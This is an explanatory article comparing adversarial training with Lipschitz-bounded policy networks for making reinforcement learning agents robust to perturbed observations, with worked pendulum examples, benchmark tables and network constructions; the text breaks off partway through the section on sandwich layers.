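# Can Lipschitz-Constrained Policy Networks Replace or Supplement Adversarial Training in Robust Reinforcement Learning?

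## What are the two approaches, and where does the question come from?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers have used this method to play Atari games from raw pixels and to control robots, but they have also found that a small error in what the agent observes can ruin its performance.

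The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the agent learns under attack or with an objective that penalises it for being easy to attack. A smaller body of work instead constrains the network so that, whatever weights it learns, its output can never change faster relative to its input than a chosen rate, the Lipschitz bound. The question is whether such a network makes adversarial training unnecessary or makes it work better.

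### An agent that balances a pendulum

The running example is *Pendulum*, a small simulated task from the Farama Foundation's widely used library of test environments. A rod swings from a fixed pivot, and a motor can twist it either way with a torque of up to 2 newton-metres. The agent has to swing the rod up and keep it upright. At each step it receives the cosine and sine of the rod's angle θ from upright, along with the angular velocity, and chooses a torque. The reward for the step is −(θ² + 0.1 × velocity² + 0.001 × torque²). The highest reward is 0, when the rod is upright and still with the motor off, and the lowest is about −16.3. An episode lasts 200 steps. A rod that hangs still gets −π², or about −9.9, at every step, for a total of about −1,970.

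The state is the full truth about the environment at a given moment. The observation is whatever the agent gets of it, which may be partial or wrong. The policy is the function, here a neural network, that maps the observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of the company's introduction to the field, explains the usual refinement, which is to shrink a reward that lies t steps in the future by a factor γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1:

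return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now. Discounting is partly a convenience, since an endless sum of undiscounted rewards may not converge. In practice, experimenters usually report undiscounted totals. The natural return is the return when nobody interferes with the observations.

### When the readings are wrong

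Sensor readings contain errors. Suppose the rod leans slightly to the left, with a sine of 0.05, and the sensor reads 0.1 too low. The agent receives −0.05, as if the rod leaned to the right, so a policy that pushes against the lean pushes the rod further left. Random noise would cause this occasionally, whereas worst-case errors cause it exactly when it does harm. Robust reinforcement learning plans for the worst case. This is useful even if there is no real attacker, because a policy that withstands the most damaging errors of a given size also withstands the ordinary ones.

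An observation perturbation changes what the agent sees but not the true state. Two norms are commonly used to measure its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An error of (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) in the three pendulum readings has ℓ∞ size 0.1 and ℓ2 size 0.17, which are close. The gap is much larger for images. Changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 and an ℓ2 size of 1, so a guarantee against all ℓ2 errors up to 0.1 does not cover that change.

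The budget ε is the size of the largest perturbation the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. Even a tiny budget can do damage. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a standard agent on the video game Pong, and it won 21 to 0. When they let an attacker shift each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, a single grey level, the agent lost 21 to 0.

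Most work gives the attacker a new budget of ε at every step. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, instead cap the total over the whole episode, which makes the same ε much stricter. An attacker allowed an ℓ2 error of 0.1 at each of 200 steps can reach a total of about 1.4 by their measure.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the setting its standard formalization, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and action alone. Zhang and colleagues add, for each state s, a set B(s) of readings the attacker may substitute, usually everything within ε of s. At each step, the attacker picks a reading ν(s) from B(s), the policy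 chooses an action based on ν(s), and the environment moves on from the true state s under that action. The attacker can therefore affect the rod only by misleading the agent. In the older robust decision process, the agent observes the true state but the physics changes, for example because the rod is heavier.

The worst-case return of a policy is its expected return against the attacker who lowers it most. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, repeated updates much like those used to evaluate a policy in an ordinary decision process converge to this value. Finding the best policy is harder. An ordinary decision process always has an optimal deterministic policy, but they showed that under attack a policy that acts partly at random can beat every deterministic one, and sometimes no single policy is best in every state. In their three-state toy example, the policy that is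 optimal without an attacker gets no reward under attack, because the attacker can always make one state look like another. A policy that ignores its observations and acts at random still gets some reward. An agent can become more robust by relying less on its observations, but this lowers its return when there is no attack.

### How an attack works

Nobody can compute the best attacker exactly for a neural network in a realistic task, so researchers approximate it. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) describes two versions of the problem. In the first, the attacker looks for the sequence of errors that lowers the return over the whole episode. Gradient methods can do this directly if the attacker knows the physics and the reward and can differentiate both. Otherwise, the attacker commonly uses the second version,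 which works one step at a time and looks for the error v within the budget that moves the policy's output furthest from π(x), regardless of the effect on the return.

The standard tool for the one-step version is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts with a small random error, because at zero error the gradient vanishes and gives no direction. It then computes the gradient of the change in output with respect to each reading, moves each reading by a fixed step in the direction that increases the change, brings any error that exceeds the budget back to its limit, and repeats. Suppose ε is 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, the step is 0.04, and the random start is (0.02, −0.05, 0.01). If the gradient stays positive for the first reading, negative for the second and positive for the third, the error moves to (0.06, −0.09, 0.05), then to (0.10, −0.10, 0.09), then to (0.10, −0.10, 0.10), where it stays.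 This small example takes three steps, but a strong PGD attack on a real network may need thousands of iterations to estimate robustness accurately, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025).

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates adversarial training for image classifiers as a nested optimisation, in which an attacker chooses the perturbation that maximises the loss and training chooses the weights that minimise this worst-case loss. For reinforcement learning, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) sorts the methods into two families. Attack-driven methods run the agent on corrupted observations and train it on the resulting experience. Regularisation-based methods leave the observations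 unchanged and add a term to the training loss that bounds the effect an attack could have.

### The Lipschitz bound

A function f has Lipschitz bound L if, for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂,

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

With L = 4, a reading error of size 0.1 changes the torque by at most 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which the inequality holds. The function f(x) = 3x has constant 3, and 5 is also a valid bound for it, just a wasteful one. (Barbara and colleagues write γ for the bound, the letter most of the field keeps for the discount factor.)

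The pendulum shows why one might want a Lipschitz bound. The best policy for swinging it up flips the torque's direction at sharp boundaries. A network whose output goes from +1 to −1 when the reading moves by 0.01 has a Lipschitz constant of at least 200. With L = 4, the same flip requires the reading to change by at least 0.5, so a smaller error cannot cause it. But if the right action does flip across a thin line, a smooth policy has to be somewhat wrong near that line.

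Nearly every ordinary feed-forward network has a finite Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that after normal training its value is unknown, and the estimate that is easy to compute is far too large to be useful. Calculating the constant exactly is NP-hard, which makes it infeasible for large networks. A Lipschitz-bounded policy avoids this problem because its architecture guarantees that the constant stays within a chosen bound L for every setting of the weights. Training therefore searches only among policies that satisfy the bound.

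### A failed attack and a proof

Zhang and colleagues used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train an agent to make a simulated two-legged figure walk, with no protection against attacks. Its return was about 4,620 without an attack and between 4,469 and 4,589 under three attacks: random noise, an attack guided by the agent's own estimates of how good each state is, and one that pushes the action as far as possible from the original. A fourth attack, Robust Sarsa, cut the return to 914. It first learns how much each action is worth to this particular policy, then steers the agent towards bad ones. Testing with only the first three attacks would have made the agent seem robust.

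The agent was the same throughout, and only the attack had improved. A failed attack shows only that this attack, with these settings, did not succeed. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* gives some reason to trust PGD on a single classification. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and got nearly the same loss every time, so PGD is probably not missing much that other gradient methods would find. They acknowledge that isolated worse points could still exist. This evidence carries over poorly to agents, because an episode is a chain of hundreds of decisions and the largest change to one action is not necessarily the most harmful.

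A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within ε can change an action, or push the return below a stated value. It covers every attack within that budget, including unknown ones. *LiST* (2026), a paper on Lipschitz training for classifiers, explains that the score under attack is an upper bound on true robustness, because the attack may have missed the worst case, and the certified score is a lower bound. The gap between the two can be wide. Li and colleagues point out that the useful certificate for an agent is usually a lower bound on total reward, which is much harder to establish than the stability of one decision because every action affects what comes next.

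Certificates can also mislead. Brau and colleagues stress that a certified decision is stable but not necessarily right. For example, a policy that outputs zero torque for every observation has L = 0 and a perfect certificate for any ε, but it never raises the rod. Conversely, a network can be very hard to fool even when no one can prove it.

The two kinds of evidence also don't correspond exactly to the two methods. Brau and colleagues list adversarial training as a method that gives no guarantee, which is fair for methods that train against attacks. But many regularisation-based methods compute guaranteed limits on the policy's output during training, and Zhang and colleagues get certificates from them as a by-product. Each certificate holds only around one observation, so the next observation needs a new calculation. The Lipschitz bound L holds for all observations, before the agent has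 seen any of them.

### Replace or supplement

Barbara and colleagues, at the University of Sydney, compared Lipschitz-bounded policies with unconstrained ones on pendulum swing-up and Pong, and found the bounded ones more robust. They did not train any policy adversarially for comparison. They end their paper with the open question of whether Lipschitz-bounded policies can "augment or alleviate the need for adversarial training". "Augment" and "alleviate" both need definitions before an experiment can test either possibility.

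"Replace" means that a Lipschitz-bounded policy, with no adversarial training, reaches the same worst-case return as an adversarially trained policy at the same natural return. Matching the natural return matters as much as matching the worst-case return. Andam and colleagues tested two regularisation-based methods on a simulated running task. SA-Reg fell from a natural return of 4,903 to 3,796 under the worst attack, while Radial fell only from 4,054 to 4,028. Radial ended higher under attack but started about 850 points lower, so neither method beats the other. Ranking policies only by the size of the drop would put the zero-torque policy first. Nobody can compute the true worst case for policies like these, so in practice "worst-case return" means the lowest return that the strongest available attacks produce, together with a certificate where one exists.

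"Supplement" means that the two methods together beat either one alone, again at equal natural return, or match the better one with fewer environment steps or less computing time. Attack-driven training uses many environment steps because it has to collect extra attacked episodes.

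## How does adversarial training work in reinforcement learning, and what does it cost?

For agents, adversarial training has the same nested form as for image classifiers, with the worst-case return as the objective:

max over π of [ min over ν of J(π∘ν) ]

Here π∘ν is the policy π acting on the readings that the attacker ν picks from the allowed set B(s), and J is the expected return. The inner problem is the computationally demanding one because the worst attacker depends on the policy, which changes constantly during training. Attack-driven methods keep retraining an attacker alongside the agent, a step that regularisation-based methods avoid.

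### Training against a learned attacker

Early attack-driven methods corrupted observations with a few gradient steps and trained the agent on the result. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that such attacks were usually too weak to produce a robust policy. The attacks also treat each step separately. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) call this kind of attacker myopic because it can stop the agent from taking the best action now but does not plan a series of small errors that leads the agent into a trap.

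Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the attacker by reinforcement learning too. If the policy is frozen, the policy and the environment together form an ordinary decision process from the attacker's side. The attacker sees the true state s, and its "action" is a reading ŝ from B(s). The next state s′ then follows with probability

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a).

Here p is the environment's rule for the next state, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's reward. When the agent's policy is frozen, the attacker faces an ordinary decision process, which always has an optimal policy. Every frozen policy therefore has a strongest attacker, and any standard algorithm can search for it. In the pendulum task, the attacker would receive the three true readings, output three errors, and get a reward of about 9.9 for every step in which the rod hangs still.

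This attack, SA-RL, only approximates the strongest attacker because a neural network has to learn it, but it was much stronger than earlier attacks. It needs no access to the policy's weights or gradients. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the running HalfCheetah. Robust Sarsa, the attack that revealed the walking agent's weakness in their earlier paper, made these robots stop and collect less than a tenth of their usual return. SA-RL made them run backwards and collect a large negative return.

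ATLA, short for alternating training with learned adversaries, turns the attack into a training method by repeating two phases:

1. Freeze the policy. Run episodes in which the attacker picks the readings, and update the attacker to lower the return.
2. Freeze the attacker. Run new episodes under its attacks, and update the policy to raise the return.

Both phases can use the standard PPO loss:

L_PPO = −E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−c, 1+c) · A ) ]

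The advantage A estimates how much better an action was than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The ratio ρ = π(a|s) / π_old(a|s) compares the action's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that collected the data. Minimising the loss makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. The clip function keeps ρ between 1−c and 1+c, with c around 0.2, which removes the incentive to change the policy too much in one update. In the first phase, the loss is applied to the attacker's network, using the flipped rewards. In the second phase, it is applied to the policy, which takes the false reading ν(s) as input, and the advantages come from the attacked episodes.

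An agent that trains under a fixed attacker never sees the true state, so earlier observations are useful. For example, a pendulum reading that contradicts the last three is probably wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that policies with memory (an LSTM network) were more robust than feed-forward ones.

SA-RL scales badly because its attacker must output one number for every number the agent observes, which for a video game means a whole image. Sun and colleagues noticed that an attack matters only through its effect on the agent's action, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions. Their attack, PA-AD, has two parts. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the direction in which to push the policy's output. An "actor", a gradient search that needs no training, finds the perturbation within ε that pushes the output furthest in that direction. Sun and colleagues proved that, for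 some set of directions, pushing as far as possible gives a strongest attack.

On the pendulum, the director would output a single number, such as a torque of −2 when the rod already leans that way. For a policy without randomness, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, write the actor's task as

ŝ = argmin over x in B(s) of ‖π(x) − â‖²,

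where â is the director's bad action and x runs over the readings the attacker may substitute. PA-ATLA is ATLA with this attacker. It needs the policy's gradients, which is no obstacle during training.

Training against a learned attacker can make the agent overfit to that attacker. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) observed that a PA-ATLA agent on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure, learned to hop on one leg, which they suspect was due to overfitting. They also point out that the attacker may fail to converge, which would make the agent look more robust than it is.

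### Penalising what an attacker could do

Regularisation-based methods minimise

L = L_RL + κ · L_robust,

where L_RL is the ordinary loss, such as L_PPO, and the weight κ sets how much robustness counts. They differ in L_robust.

**SA-Reg** penalises the largest change in the action distribution that any allowed reading could cause:

L_SA = E[ max over ŝ in B(s) of D( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) ) ]

The expectation is over the states the agent visits, and D is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, in practice the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Robot policies usually sample each action from a normal distribution with mean μ and a standard deviation σ that does not depend on the state. The divergence is then ½(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / σ², summed over the components of the action. If a false reading can move the mean torque from 1.0 to 1.4 and σ is 0.5, the penalty is ½ × 0.16 /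 0.25 = 0.32. SA-Reg is a smoothness penalty that discourages large changes in the policy's output near the visited states but sets no limit on them.

Finding the inner maximum exactly takes too much computation. One option is to bound it. For example, if a neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ and each input may be wrong by up to 0.1, its output may be wrong by at most 0.5. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives guaranteed lower and upper limits on the policy's output, though they are usually wider than the true range. Convex relaxations use the same principle to get tighter limits. The other option is gradient search with random noise, which can miss the maximum. When Andam and colleagues compared the two methods during training, they found a very large gap, so at least one of them was far from the true maximum.

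They also found that the original SA-Reg code made the noise in the search too small, so the search hardly left its starting point, especially early in training when the budget is still tiny. Later projects that built on this code inherited the fault.

The case for SA-Reg is a bound on what an attacker can take away. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam and colleagues corrected a constant in the original version and obtained

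J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ [ 2·R_max / (1−γ)² ] · E[ D_TV(π, π_wc) ].

π_wc is the policy under its worst attacker, R_max is the largest absolute reward, and D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bracket equals 20,000. But a discounted return can never leave the range from −100 to 100, so no attacker could cost the agent more than 200. The inequality is informative only if the average distance is below 0.01. It is a reason to make the penalty small, and at realistic values it guarantees very little.

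**RADIAL** goes after the training loss itself. It computes L_PPO as if an attacker had already interfered, replacing ρ with

ρ_wc = π_wc(a|s) / π_old(a|s).

In this formula, π_wc is a pessimistic version of the policy that RADIAL builds from the output limits. It gives an action that turned out better than average the lowest probability that any allowed reading could give it, and an action that turned out worse the highest. Suppose a torque of 1.0 worked well and the limits let the mean lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1.2. RADIAL then uses the mean farthest from 1.0, which is 0.5. If the torque had worked badly, RADIAL would use a mean of 1.0. The resulting loss is an upper bound on the ordinary loss under attack. According to Andam and colleagues, RADIAL's published code minimises a different loss from the one in its paper.

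Both penalties look at one decision at a time. Liang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that walks home past a bomb. A policy that passes close to the bomb may change its action only slightly under attack and still die, whereas one that takes a wider path survives the same error. Their method, **WocaR**, trains an extra network Q_wc to estimate the return that would follow an action if the attacker did its worst from then on. Its training target is

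y = r + γ · min over â in A_adv(s′) of Q_wc(s′, â).

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and A_adv(s′) is the set of actions that an attacker could induce there, which WocaR reads off the output limits. Three losses then do the work:

- L_est = mean of (y − Q_wc(s, a))² fits the extra network to its targets.
- L_wst = −mean of Σₐ π(a|s) · Q_wc(s, a) moves the policy towards actions with a high worst-case value.
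- L_reg = mean of w(s) · max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)) is SA-Reg with a weight for each state. The weight w(s) is the gap between the values of the best and worst actions in s, so smoothness counts most where a mistake is expensive.

All of this uses episodes the agent has already collected. Because the output limits are too wide, A_adv contains some actions that no attacker could cause, and the exact solution for Q_wc would be lower than the true worst case. A trained network only approximates that solution, so it can guide training but provides no guarantee. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same construction to safety costs, where the worst case is a maximum instead of a minimum.

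**Advis**, the newest of these methods, removes the extra network. Andam and colleagues reweight each episode the agent has collected by the product of π_wc(a|s) / π_old(a|s) over its steps, which estimates what the pessimistic policy π_wc would have earned. The loss raises this estimate or shrinks its distance from the natural return. Long products are unstable (a ratio of 0.9 at each of 100 steps multiplies to about 0.00003), so Advis works on short windows of an episode and raises the budget gradually.

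### Hours, environment steps and settings

Andam and colleagues timed the methods on HalfCheetah, with the same small network and 2 million training steps for each.

| Method | Total hours | Of which collecting data | Total relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no protection | 1.18 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| SA-Reg | 2.19 | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| RADIAL | 2.40 | 0.38 | 2.0 |
| WocaR | 2.49 | 0.38 | 2.1 |
| SA-ATLA (attacker outputs readings) | 2.53 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
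| PA-ATLA (attacker outputs a bad action) | 4.57 | 2.83 | 3.9 |

Robust training takes roughly twice as long as standard training, and PA-ATLA takes nearly four times as long. PA-ATLA's smaller attacker saves little time on HalfCheetah, where each observation has only 17 readings. The method spends most of its time collecting data, presumably because it runs a gradient search for every perturbation. Advis took 1.67 hours with a similar batch size. It took 0.87 hours with more environments running in parallel, so that figure is a poor comparison.

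SA-ATLA takes only slightly longer to train than RADIAL, but it needs about twice as many environment steps because it runs separate episodes for the attacker and the agent. Those steps take little time in a fast simulator, but they could take up most of the training time on a physical robot. Liang and colleagues found that WocaR reached its final performance on the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d with half the training steps of the ATLA methods and half the running time of the best earlier method. On Atari games, where they trained every method for 6 million frames, SA-Reg took about 35 hours, RADIAL 17 and WocaR 18.

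More computation did not reliably produce more robustness. Andam and colleagues tested each agent against more than 2,000 learned attackers. PA-ATLA's HalfCheetah agent fell from a natural return of 4,294 to 1,934, while the SA-Reg agent kept 3,796 with half the training time. On Walker2d, PA-ATLA did better, with 1,624 to SA-Reg's 401. WocaR fell to −89 on HalfCheetah, but the researchers had removed its smoothness term, as they did for every method that usually borrows one from SA-Reg. Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three robots, but its natural return on Hopper was 2,600, against 3,555 for SA-Reg.

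Choosing the weight κ adds computation, because researchers usually train many agents with different values to find it. ATLA also requires searching over the attacker's learning rates. In the *Unified and Constrained View*, Andam and colleagues instead adjust the weight during training, raising it when the estimated gap between natural and worst-case return exceeds a tolerated fraction and lowering it otherwise. With SA-Reg's penalty, this took about 19 minutes longer and raised the worst-case return on HalfCheetah by about 1,000, to 4,802, with no loss of natural return. On Hopper, it lowered the natural return from 3,555 to 2,276 and did not improve the return under attack.

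### How much natural return does robustness cost?

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary PPO with ARPO, which trains directly on the worst-case objective. ARPO's natural return was lower than PPO's by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant, but ARPO agents performed far better under the worst of six attacks. The table gives each method's natural return followed by its lowest return under attack, and includes SA-Reg and the remedy Li and colleagues propose, BARPO.

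| Task | PPO | ARPO | SA-Reg | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

The losses of up to 72% occurred with ARPO and don't apply to adversarial training in general. SA-Reg lost about 5% of the natural return on HalfCheetah and almost nothing on Ant, and it scored higher than PPO on the other two tasks. Each score is from the median of 17 agents per method, and some scores vary widely between episodes, so small differences in the table mean little.

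Li and colleagues attribute ARPO's losses to the path that training takes. Gradient methods stop at a stationary point, where no small change to the policy improves the objective. The researchers proved that ordinary training and ARPO approach such points at the same rate, with no guarantee that the point is the best one. But the two objectives have different stationary points. The worst-case return is never higher than the natural return, so adding the strongest attacker lowers the objective, slightly for robust policies and a lot for fragile ones.

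Adversarial training can stall at a mediocre policy. Suppose a robot earns a modest return by standing still, and no attacker can reduce that return much. To learn to run, the robot must first run clumsily. Ordinary training rewards clumsy running, but under the strongest attacker the clumsy runner falls over. Every small step away from standing still therefore lowers the robot's return under attack, and learning stalls. Li and colleagues call such points sticky. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended up at a poor policy.

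BARPO still trains on attacked observations but uses a weaker attacker, which looks for the false observation that most changes the action distribution, measured by KL divergence, and ignores the return. SA-Reg uses the same inner problem, but in BARPO the agent then acts on the false observation. The weaker attacker makes the valleys shallower, so training can cross them. Compared with ARPO, this change alone raised the natural return by 75% on Hopper, 104% on Walker2d, 156% on HalfCheetah and 113% on Ant. The return under the worst attack rose by 4%, 173%, 209% and 61%, respectively.

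BARPO also mixes in the ordinary PPO objective, which accounts for much of the recovery in natural return. When Li and colleagues added that objective to ARPO, natural return on HalfCheetah rose from 1,412 to 4,997, slightly above BARPO's. BARPO's weaker attacker still improved robustness, as its worst return on that task was almost three times that of ARPO with the PPO objective. Compared with the best of SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR, BARPO's worst return was 4% higher on Hopper, 154% higher on Walker2d, 40% higher on HalfCheetah and 20% higher on Ant.

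### Do robustness and return conflict in principle?

A method that never trains against an attacker might avoid the loss if the loss comes only from how agents train, but no method can avoid a loss that comes from the task.

The case for a real conflict is that a state-adversarial process need not have a single best policy. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a target while avoiding traps. It follows the exact optimal policy from a lookup table, with no neural network involved. An attacker who can shift its observed position by one cell can repeatedly send it into a trap. Smoothing a network would not help this agent, because the right action differs between neighbouring cells. A policy that remembers past observations does better, so part of the difficulty comes from acting on one observation at a time.

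Li and colleagues use a restricted version of the process, developed in earlier work by some of the same researchers, in which the attacker may substitute only readings that have the same best action as the true state. An optimal robust policy then always exists, and it is the ordinary optimal policy. Whatever reading the attacker picks, this policy takes the action that is best in the true state, so it keeps its full natural return. No policy can do better under attack, because the attacker can always leave the observations unchanged, and no policy has a higher natural return than the optimal one.

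Both results are correct, so the dispute is about which assumption fits real tasks. Li and colleagues hold that the restricted version covers most practical ones. This is plausible for Pong, where the player has a few possible moves and shifting every pixel by a grey level rarely changes the best one. The condition fails for the pendulum near the lines where the best torque changes direction, and it is also hard to defend for the robots in their own experiments. The robots' joint torques vary continuously, so the best torque for a slightly different posture is usually slightly different too, and an attacker who may alter every reading by up to ε will nearly always break the condition. A small violation may do little damage, but the theorem does not bound that damage.

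BARPO's results don't prove either view. On Hopper, it had a higher return than PPO without an attack, which suggests that robust training need not sacrifice return. But under the worst attack it kept only 36% of its natural return, whereas an optimal policy in Li and colleagues' sense would have kept all of it. Either attacks with this budget change the best action, or training doesn't reach the best policy, and the experiments don't show which.

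## How can a network be built so that its output cannot change too fast?

A trained network's Lipschitz constant is hard to measure, which makes it difficult to get a policy with a small constant by training ordinary networks and discarding any whose constant is too high.

A ReLU neuron passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so for a given input each neuron is either on or off. As long as no neuron switches, the network multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant, and the most that a matrix can stretch a vector is easy to calculate. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest such stretch over all the on/off patterns that some input can produce. A network with 96 hidden neurons has up to 2⁹⁶ patterns, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

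*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, even with only two layers of weights. The proof shows that a program for this problem could also minimise a concave quadratic function over a cube, which is itself NP-hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that approximating the constant of a three-layer ReLU network to within any fixed factor is also NP-hard. Unless P = NP, every fast method for finding an upper bound must give one that is far too high on some networks. Such a method can still be accurate on others, so researchers design networks for which a good bound is easy to find.

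### Multiplying the layers

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. It stretches some directions more than others, and its largest singular value, ‖W‖, is the most it stretches any of them. Stretches multiply along a chain. If the first layer can double a difference and the second can triple it, the two together can multiply it by at most 6. ReLU, tanh and most other activation functions never change faster than their input, so they add nothing. For a network with K layers, this gives the product bound:

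Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

A small example shows how loose this can be. Take

f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · x), with W₁ = diag(2, 0.5) and W₂ = diag(0.5, 2).

The first layer doubles the first number and halves the second. After a ReLU, the last layer halves the first and doubles the second. The output is (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)), so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. But each matrix has a largest singular value of 2, so the product bound is 4. That bound would be exact if the two numbers were swapped between the layers, because both layers would then double the same number. The product bound allows for such a swap, but ReLU cannot perform one because it acts on each number separately.

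**Spectral normalisation** turns the product bound into a construction. Training adjusts a free matrix A, and the layer uses

W = A / ‖A‖.

Every layer now has a largest singular value of exactly 1, so the whole network has a guaranteed bound of 1 whatever A is. In the example, the matrices become diag(1, 0.25) and diag(0.25, 1), and the output is (0.25 · ReLU(x₁), 0.25 · ReLU(x₂)). The true constant is therefore 0.25, which makes the network four times smoother than the designer required. Tightness is the largest sensitivity that a search finds divided by the guaranteed bound, and here it is 0.25. Raising the allowed bound to 4 would restore the original function, but the designer could then guarantee only a bound of 4 for a function whose true constant is 1.

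Computing ‖A‖ exactly after every training update is slow, so programs usually estimate it by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by A and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction A stretches most. Brau and colleagues warn that the estimate approaches the true value from below. For diag(2, 0.5), whose norm is 2, and a starting vector of (1, 1), the first two estimates are 1.46 and 1.996. Dividing A by an underestimate leaves a layer whose largest singular value is slightly above 1, so the claimed bound does not hold. Methods that approach the value from above avoid this problem.

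### Layers that keep every direction

Spectral normalisation gives a loose bound because it divides the whole weight matrix by one number, which shrinks even the singular values that were already small. Two other constructions are designed to bring all the singular values close to 1.

The **almost-orthogonal layer**, or AOL, rescales each column of A separately:

W = A · D, where D is diagonal and D_ii = ( Σⱼ |AᵀA|_ij )^(−1/2).

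The entries of AᵀA measure how much the columns of A overlap. If the columns don't overlap, the formula divides each one by its own length. If they do, it divides by more, enough to keep the largest singular value at or below 1. In the example, AᵀA for the first layer is diag(4, 0.25), so D is diag(0.5, 2) and W is the identity matrix. The same happens in the second layer, so the network's Lipschitz bound and Lipschitz constant are both 1. The result is worse when columns overlap, because some singular values fall below 1. For the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), the layer's singular values are 1 and 0.41. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) reports that, in practice, training tends to produce AOL matrices whose columns barely overlap.

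The **Cayley layer** makes W exactly orthogonal, so that it rotates its input without changing any length. It starts from a free square matrix P:

S = P − Pᵀ, W = (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹.

Suppose P has 0.5 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Then W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53 degrees. Every P gives an orthogonal W, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust P freely. The linear layers then preserve the size of any change in their input, so any remaining looseness in the bound comes from the activations. However, a square orthogonal layer cannot shrink an irrelevant reading.

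Policies that take images as input usually use convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position in the image. A convolution is also a linear map, but its matrix is enormous. A Fourier transform splits that matrix into many small ones, one per frequency, and the network can then apply the Cayley formula to each one separately. Every layer has to compute a Fourier transform and its inverse.

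All of these formulas run on every forward and backward pass during training. After training, the program can usually compute W once and store it, so the finished policy is as fast as an ordinary one. The Fourier versions are an exception because they still have to compute the transforms.

### From a bound of 1 to a bound of L

A stack of K layers, each with a bound of 1, also has a bound of 1. To get a chosen L, Barbara and colleagues scale the input and the output:

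π(x) = √L · g_K( … g₂( g₁( √L · x ) ) … ).

With L = 4, the network doubles the pendulum readings at the input and the torque at the output, so a difference between two readings can grow by at most a factor of 4. Using only layers with a bound of 1 is not in itself a limitation, because every function with bound L is a rescaled function with bound 1, as *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) also notes.

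### Sandwich layers

The product bound uses only the fact that an activation cannot increase the distance between two inputs. But ReLU and tanh also act on each neuron separately, with a slope between 0 and 1. If v is the change entering one neuron's activation and w is the change leaving it, then w is zero or has the same sign as v, and it is no larger in magnitude, so w² ≤ w · v.

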